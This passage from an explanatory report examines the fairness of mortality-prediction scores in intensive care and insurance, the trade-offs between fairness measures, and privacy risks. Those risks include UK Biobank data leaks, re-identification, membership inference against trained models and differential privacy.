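| White | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Black | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic | 8.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% |
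| Other | 15.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

SOFA alone gave all four groups nearly the same average risk, although their death rates ranged from 9% to 16%. Adding age, the main variable in any life table, brought predictions closer to actual death rates for White, Black and Hispanic patients without using race. However, the excess predicted risk for Black patients fell only from 1.6 to 1.4 percentage points, and the prediction for the "other" group got worse. Using age to ration care also has the drawback of lowering old people's priority.

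*Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* reports an audit of the newest version of SOFA. The score ranked patients by risk equally well among men and among women (AUC 0.77), but women died more often than men with the same score. With calibration intercepts of 0.12 for women and −0.09 for men, a predicted risk of 7% corresponded to an actual risk of about 7.8% for women and 6.4% for men.

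The largest error in that audit was for the 14% of patients with no recorded race. They died at nearly twice the overall rate, and their odds of death were about 1.9 times what the score implied. Staff may have had no chance to ask the sickest patients about their race. Sarkar and colleagues, like many auditors, left out patients with unknown ethnicity, and audits that do this can miss the people for whom a score is most wrong.

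#### What a smaller audit can detect

Modenesi and colleagues also audited APACHE IVa, using 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals. It predicted a death rate of 11.0%, but the observed rate was 8.1%. Most of the error was in low-risk patients, who made up about half of the total. It predicted that 5.4% of them would die, and 2.4% did. A machine learning model trained at other hospitals had no detectable error in the same patients.

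The audit found no difference between Black and White patients for either model. This does not contradict Sarkar and colleagues, whose APACHE figures amount to a racial gap of roughly one percentage point at predicted death rates of about 11% to 12%. The interval for the machine learning model's overall gap ran from −1.1 to 3.8 points, so an audit of this size could easily miss a gap of one point. Hispanic patients could not be compared because most of them came from a handful of hospitals.

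### Repairs to a machine learning model

*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) tested several repairs on a neural network that predicts death in intensive care. The test set was 4,400 stays in the MIMIC-IV database, 494 of which ended in death.

One repair, reweighting, gives some patients more influence during training. It cut false alarms almost to zero in every group, and accuracy and AUC stayed high. But the median share of deaths it caught fell to between 15% and 45%, depending on ethnicity, compared with about 70% to 96% for the original model and the other repairs. Auditors who compared only false alarm rates would have chosen the reweighted model even though it missed most of the deaths.

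To reduce the disparity, the researchers retrained the last part of the network on a sample with equal numbers of patients from every combination of ethnicity, sex and type of insurance. The false alarm rate fell from 31% to 23% for patients on Medicare and from 23% to 18% for those on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, which narrowed the gap between them from eight percentage points to five. The model still caught about 80% of deaths or more in each insurance group.

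The share of deaths the repaired model identified also varied within broad groups. It identified 80.5% of deaths among Black patients overall, including 17 of 18 among Black women on Medicare and two of five among Black women with other insurance. Five deaths are far too few to establish a difference, and half of the 30 subgroups had five deaths or fewer. Dividing patients into smaller groups can reveal failures that broad groups hide, but it weakens the evidence about each group.

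### Why fairness measures conflict

Medicare mostly covers people aged 65 and over, who die more often, which helps explain why they also had more false alarms. When groups have different death rates, a model generally cannot have the same error rates in each group if the people it flags are also equally likely to die in each group.

Suppose that 10% of one group and 20% of another die within the horizon. In both groups, half of the people the model flags die, and the model misses 40% of the deaths. For 1,000 people in each group:

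| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged people who die | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged people who survive | 60 | 120 |
| All survivors | 900 | 800 |
| False alarm rate (share of survivors flagged) | 6.7% | 15% |

A survivor in the second group is more than twice as likely to have received a false alarm. In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $v$ the share of flagged people who die, then

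$$\text{false alarm rate} = s \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-v}{v}$$

If $s$ and $v$ are the same in both groups, the false alarm rates can match only if the base rates match or every flag is correct ($v = 1$).

Lowering the second group's false alarm rate to 6.7% would mean wrongly flagging only 53 survivors. If the share of flagged people who die must stay at 50%, the model can flag only 53 of the 200 people who die, so it misses 73% of them instead of 40%. If it must still flag 120 of the people who die, 69% of those flagged in the second group die, compared with 50% in the first. A doctor would then have to know a patient's group to interpret a flag.

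Alexandra Chouldechova described this conflict between calibration and equal error rates in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a related result in 2016. Better training does not remove it. A multicalibrated model, whose stated risks match the death rate in every listed group, will still have unequal false alarm rates wherever the base rates differ, as they do between men and women. In the life table, the four-year risk of death at age 52 is 2.5% for men and 1.5% for women. If the model identifies 70% of deaths in each sex, and 12.5% of the people it flags in each sex die, it wrongly flags 12.6% of the men who survive and 7.5% of the women who survive.

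Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, argue that the right measure of fairness depends on how the predictions are used, and they choose calibration. Calibration suits an insurer setting a price or a doctor telling a patient their risk, because both rely on the predicted risk itself. If a flag brings extra monitoring, the share of deaths missed seems more important, since the people missed don't get the monitoring. If a flag could lead staff to withhold treatment, the false alarm rate matters most.

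### Sex, race and postcode as predictors

Life tables have long separated men and women because the difference in risk is large and appears at nearly every age. At 52, men's yearly risk of death is about 1.7 times women's, so an insurer that covers equal numbers of each and bases everyone's price on the average risk charges women about 34% more than their expected claims and men 20% less. If the women leave for cheaper cover, the death rate among the remaining customers will be 25% higher than the rate used to set the price. The European rule prevents this by applying to every insurer, so women cannot get a lower price by switching.

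Critics of sex-based pricing argue that it charges people for an average they may not resemble. If men's risk of death were 1.7 times women's at every age, a man would still outlive a woman of the same age in about 37% of pairs, and the real share is higher because the ratio narrows in old age. Critics also argue that people cannot choose their sex, and that an insurer can ask directly about some causes of the difference, such as smoking. Supporters reply that nobody chooses their age either, and that a real difference remains after such questions.

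Life expectancy at birth in the American tables differs by almost 15 years between the racial groups with the highest and lowest figures, so pricing by expected mortality would justify charging different prices by race. American life insurers once charged Black customers more. The main objection is that much of the difference comes from poverty, worse care and discrimination, so a higher price makes people pay for harm that others did to them. Sarkar and colleagues add that genetic variation is greater within ethnic groups than between them, which makes race a crude substitute for the factors that affect survival.

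The argument for using race is stronger in hospitals, because scores that ignore it overstate Black patients' risk. Whether a correction helps them depends on how the score is used. Lowering their predicted risk would raise their priority for a ventilator under the crisis plans, but it would lower their priority in a programme that offers extra care to the patients at highest risk. Sarkar and colleagues warn that simply adjusting for race might widen disparities in care. If their explanation of the error is right, recording each patient's usual kidney function would address the cause without using race.

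Removing race from a model's inputs does not make its predictions independent of race. When Al Noman and colleagues withheld the sensitive attributes from their network, its error rates changed much less than they did with reweighting. A postcode gives useful information about pollution, poverty and access to doctors, but it also indicates race where people of different races live apart. Credit records can also indicate race, because past discrimination affected who could build up savings.

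Comparing people of the same race can show whether postcode predicts mortality independently of race. It does if those in high-risk postcodes still die more often, but if the difference disappears, postcode was a proxy for race. An insurer can run this test only if it knows its customers' race, so one that avoids asking in order to be fair cannot check whether its prices are fair.

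## Privacy failures and risks

Each diagnosis or job that improves a forecast of someone's death also makes that person easier to identify in the data. Similarly, an insurer that records its customers' race can check its prices for bias, but it then holds another sensitive fact that could leak. Health records have leaked many times. Experiments have shown that a trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data, but there seems to be no public case of anyone extracting such information from a mortality model.

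### UK Biobank records online and for sale

Delphi-2M, the model that forecasts diagnoses and death, was trained on UK Biobank records. On 14 March 2026, The Guardian reported that researchers had accidentally put such records online dozens of times. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. Journals commonly ask scientists to publish their analysis code, and some scientists uploaded the data with it. UK Biobank replied that there had been no hack, that this had happened in a small proportion of cases and that the files contained no names.

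A month later, on 14 April, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its records were on offer on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff checked more than 160 listings, according to an oversight committee's report for UK Biobank (2026). Most offered summary statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records. At least one of the three seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers, according to Murray (2026) in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, although none contained names, addresses or contact details.

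Since 2024, most researchers have had to work on UK Biobank's platform, which blocks downloads of the original files but lets them export their results. No automatic check stopped them from exporting individual records as "results". One hospital said that a postgraduate had done this with a colleague's login, and another blamed a temporary employee. UK Biobank banned the institutions involved and suspended the platform on 23 April. It will stay closed until UK Biobank has a system for checking outgoing files, and an automated version is due in early 2027. The chief executive, Rory Collins, apologised in *A message to our participants*.

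UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. But its contractor obtained an extract from one seller, and the committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on the hospitals' accounts and had little chance to verify them. UK Biobank's monitoring had not detected any of the listings.

Copies downloaded before the 2024 rule are a bigger problem. About 1,500 institutions could download the data then, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that Biobank data leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year and that it is too late to recover those copies.

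By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had withdrawn. Earlier press reports about insurance companies' use of the data had led to 31 withdrawals, and reports about researchers in China had led to 166. Participants who withdraw can have their data and samples deleted, but this does not remove copies already outside UK Biobank.

### Breaches at hospitals and insurers

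NHS trusts have investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026). They referred 409 of these, or 14%, to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator. Trusts are not legally required to refer a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, so the other 86% are not necessarily failures to report. The total probably misses some breaches because trusts differ in how closely they monitor access.

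Some breaches need no technical skill. In June 2026 the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, cautioned a hospital worker who had tried to sell the Princess of Wales's medical records (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident*). Other breaches are much larger, such as one at Baylor Genetics, a US genetic testing company, that affected 2.8 million people (Fadilpašić, 2026, *2.8 million people affected by data breach at Baylor Genetics*).

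Insurers and the firms that work for them hold similar information. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims in the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom and later estimated that the attack had affected about 190 million people. In July 2025 the life insurer Allianz Life said that hackers had taken personal data on most of its 1.4 million American customers.

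None of these attacks involved a mortality model, but someone with stolen records that include names could run a published model on them. Unlike a stolen card number, a patient's diagnosis cannot be changed after a breach.

### Fake death calculators

After the life2vec article appeared in December 2023, websites and social media accounts began using the model's name, and "AI death calculators" offered to predict people's dates of death. The researchers warned on their project website that they had no connection with any of them and at least one site was fraudulent. There seems to be no reliable count of the people who used these sites or lost money to them.

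The sites could not have been running life2vec, because the model is not public, needs years of Danish register entries for each person and does not produce a date of death. A site that asks only for age, sex and a few habits can do little more than look up a life table and adjust it. Visitors to these sites gave an unknown company their date of birth, health details and perhaps an email address or card number.

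### Why removing names does not make a life anonymous

UK Biobank removes names, addresses and NHS numbers from the data it gives researchers, and it knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a participant without their cooperation. The Guardian's reporter identified one volunteer who cooperated, and found their hospital diagnoses, using only their month and year of birth and the details of one major operation. Friends, colleagues or a former spouse would often know these details.

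A rough calculation shows how little information can identify a UK Biobank participant. Participants were born over about 33 years, so about 1,250 of them share each month and year of birth. If one in 20 has had a certain operation, and the operations were spread evenly over 20 years, then about 63 of the 1,250 have had it, or about one for every four months. Someone who knows the month and year of a participant's birth and operation would find no other match about three times in four, and nearly nine times in ten if they also know the participant's sex.

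life2vec's sequences contain much more. Each one opens with the person's sex and month and year of birth, which about 3,200 of the 2.3 million people in the death task share. Denmark has 98 municipalities, so on average about 33 of those 3,200 live in the same one. Adding one of the 359 job types would often leave a single person. Anyone who found that sequence could then read eight years of income and diagnoses.

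The German model LifeSentence describes lives with only 20 types of event, yet 96% of the trajectories in its test set were unique by the eighth event. Liu and colleagues report this to show that the model could not succeed by repeating memorised templates, not to test privacy. A sequence that is unique among 13,000 people may not be unique among the more than 80 million people in Germany.

In 2019 Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye published a way to estimate how likely a re-identification is to be correct when a dataset covers only part of a population. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. UK Biobank's committee says the evidence on re-identification lacks rigour and wants outside research that accounts for newer AI models.

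### What a trained model can reveal

Deleting the training records does not remove everything the model learned from them. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. For example, if a model was trained only on heart-failure patients, membership reveals the person's diagnosis.

The attack works because models usually fit the records they trained on slightly better than new ones. The attacker compares the probability that the model gives to a record $x$ with the probability from a reference model trained on other people:

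$$\Lambda(x) = \ln p_{\text{model}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

A high value suggests that the model was trained on the record. The reference model is necessary because any good model assigns a high probability to an ordinary medical history.

In 2021 Abhyuday Jagannatha, Bhanu Pratap Singh Rawat and Hong Yu tested language models trained on clinical notes against attacks that try to identify which records were in the training data. They found leakage of up to 7%, usually measured as the share of training records the attack flags minus the share of other records it flags. Smaller models leaked less than larger ones. Models trained to fill in blanks, as life2vec was, leaked less than models trained to predict the next word, the design that Delphi-2M adapts.

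Whether 7% is worrying depends on the base rate, as it does for a flag of death. UK Biobank includes about one in 50 British people in the age range it recruited. The table applies two invented attacks to people drawn at random from that range:

| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead of 7 points, spread evenly | 53.5% | 46.5% | 2.3% |
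| Rarely flags anyone, but is usually right | 1% | 0.01% | 67% |

The first attack has a far larger advantage but reveals almost nothing about any individual. The second identifies only one member in 100, but it creates a real privacy problem for those people. They are likely to be patients with unusual histories, so an average leakage figure can hide the people most at risk.

Memorisation is a more serious failure, in which a model reproduces details of a training record. An attacker might enter a patient's known diagnoses and ask the model for the rest. Correct answers alone do not prove memorisation, because a model can predict "diabetes" after "insulin" from general medical patterns. In 2025, Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues published tests that try to distinguish memorisation from such general knowledge in models trained on health records. They found that a model revealed more about a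 patient when the attacker already knew more.

Shmatko and colleagues tested whether Delphi-2M copies its training data by having it generate complete health histories from birth. These histories resembled the training records no more closely than the records of people outside the training data did, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. The model also has only about five parameters for each person in its training data, which leaves little room to store individual histories. But the test did not simulate an attacker who starts from a real participant's first ten diagnoses. UK Biobank's committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt models trained on its records to reproduce them, and it has asked for an urgent review.

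### The forecast as sensitive information

Most privacy safeguards control who can see a person's records, but a forecast from a photograph does not require those records. Removing names does not help when whoever makes the forecast already knows who is in the photograph. A relative, employer or journalist could in principle run a model like the one for Boston's radiotherapy patients on a picture from social media without the person pictured finding out.

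Predicting survival from a photograph of someone's face has been shown possible only for patients, mostly people with cancer. There is no good evidence that a photograph of a healthy stranger reveals much beyond age. A poor forecast can still do harm if an employer believes it and promotes someone else. European law may offer some protection, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal sensitive facts count as sensitive data.

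People may also not want to know their own forecast. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine gives everyone the right to know what information others have collected about their health, and requires respect for a wish not to know. The standard example is Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder with no cure. A genetic test can show almost for certain whether a patient's child will develop it, and most of those at risk choose not to take the test.

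A mortality score gives a weaker reason for refusing, because it is much less certain and some of the risk may be treatable. A doctor who knows that a patient's tracing is alarming can hardly withhold that. The uncertainty also weakens the reason for telling. Of the people flagged in the first section's example, seven out of eight survived the four years, and all of them would have lived with the warning.

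At cancer clinics in Pennsylvania, an algorithm scored patients who had not asked for a forecast, and clinicians then decided whether to raise the subject. A patient can decline that conversation, but a doctor's invitation to discuss priorities already hints at the forecast. An insurer can also reveal something about a forecast by asking one applicant for an exam and not another. Asking people whether they want a forecast before scoring them would respect their right not to know better than asking afterward.

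### Safeguards and what they cost

Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, keeps the registers behind life2vec on its own servers, where authorised researchers work remotely. The model is kept there too, because it might reveal something about the people in its training data. The data are for research and statistics, so nobody may use the model for decisions about individuals, such as whether to insure them. These rules protect the 6 million Danes in the registers well, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the model on new people, and they do not stop a company from building a similar model from data it has bought.

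UK Biobank is moving towards the same arrangement. It wants an automated system because checking every outgoing file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Rocher prefers platforms such as OpenSAFELY, where researchers submit their code and never handle the records. Louise Thomas, who works on medical images, told the Science Media Centre that some image analysis is not feasible on UK Biobank's platform and would stop without exemptions.

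In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) use the Xianyu listings to argue that institutions must answer for what happens to data after researchers get access, because approving the researchers beforehand is not enough. The campaign group medConfidential complains in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that a project which trained a model on NHS records worked around patients' choices. Even when researchers honour a patient's later withdrawal of consent, removing that person's influence from a finished model generally requires retraining it.

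Another option is to train models on synthetic records, which researchers could share more freely than real ones. Shmatko and colleagues trained a second version of Delphi-2M only on histories that the first had generated. Tested on real people, it had an average AUC of 0.74, slightly below the original's score of about 0.76. But checking how closely synthetic records resemble real ones cannot guarantee any particular participant's privacy. Synthetic records also repeat the original model's biases, and the first model still has to be trained on real data.

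Differential privacy does give a guarantee. A training method $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. A small $\varepsilon$ means that the finished model would look nearly the same without that person. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker's odds that someone was in the data can rise by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For someone with a 2% chance of membership, $\varepsilon = 1$ keeps the attacker's estimate below about 5%, whereas $\varepsilon = 8$ would allow it to reach 98%.

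Developers can make a model differentially private by limiting how much each person can change it during training and adding random noise. The noise obscures rare patterns first, such as deaths and unusual illnesses. In 2021 Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the method sharply reduced accuracy on clinical tasks that included predicting death. The largest demographic groups also disproportionately influenced the predictions, which could worsen the gaps that fairness audits look for. Jagannatha and colleagues were more optimistic because their private models still gained from training on clinical notes and leaked little information.

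A life table needs only a count of deaths and a count of people at each age. In the first section's example of 1,280 deaths among 100,000 people aged 65, removing one person changes the risk by less than one part in a thousand. Noise that satisfies $\varepsilon = 1$ would typically change the death count by one or two, while chance alone changes it by about 36 from year to year. The table can therefore have strong privacy with almost no loss of accuracy. The exception is a table for a very small place, where readers might recognize the person behind a single death at age 41. Statistical offices commonly merge or withhold such counts.
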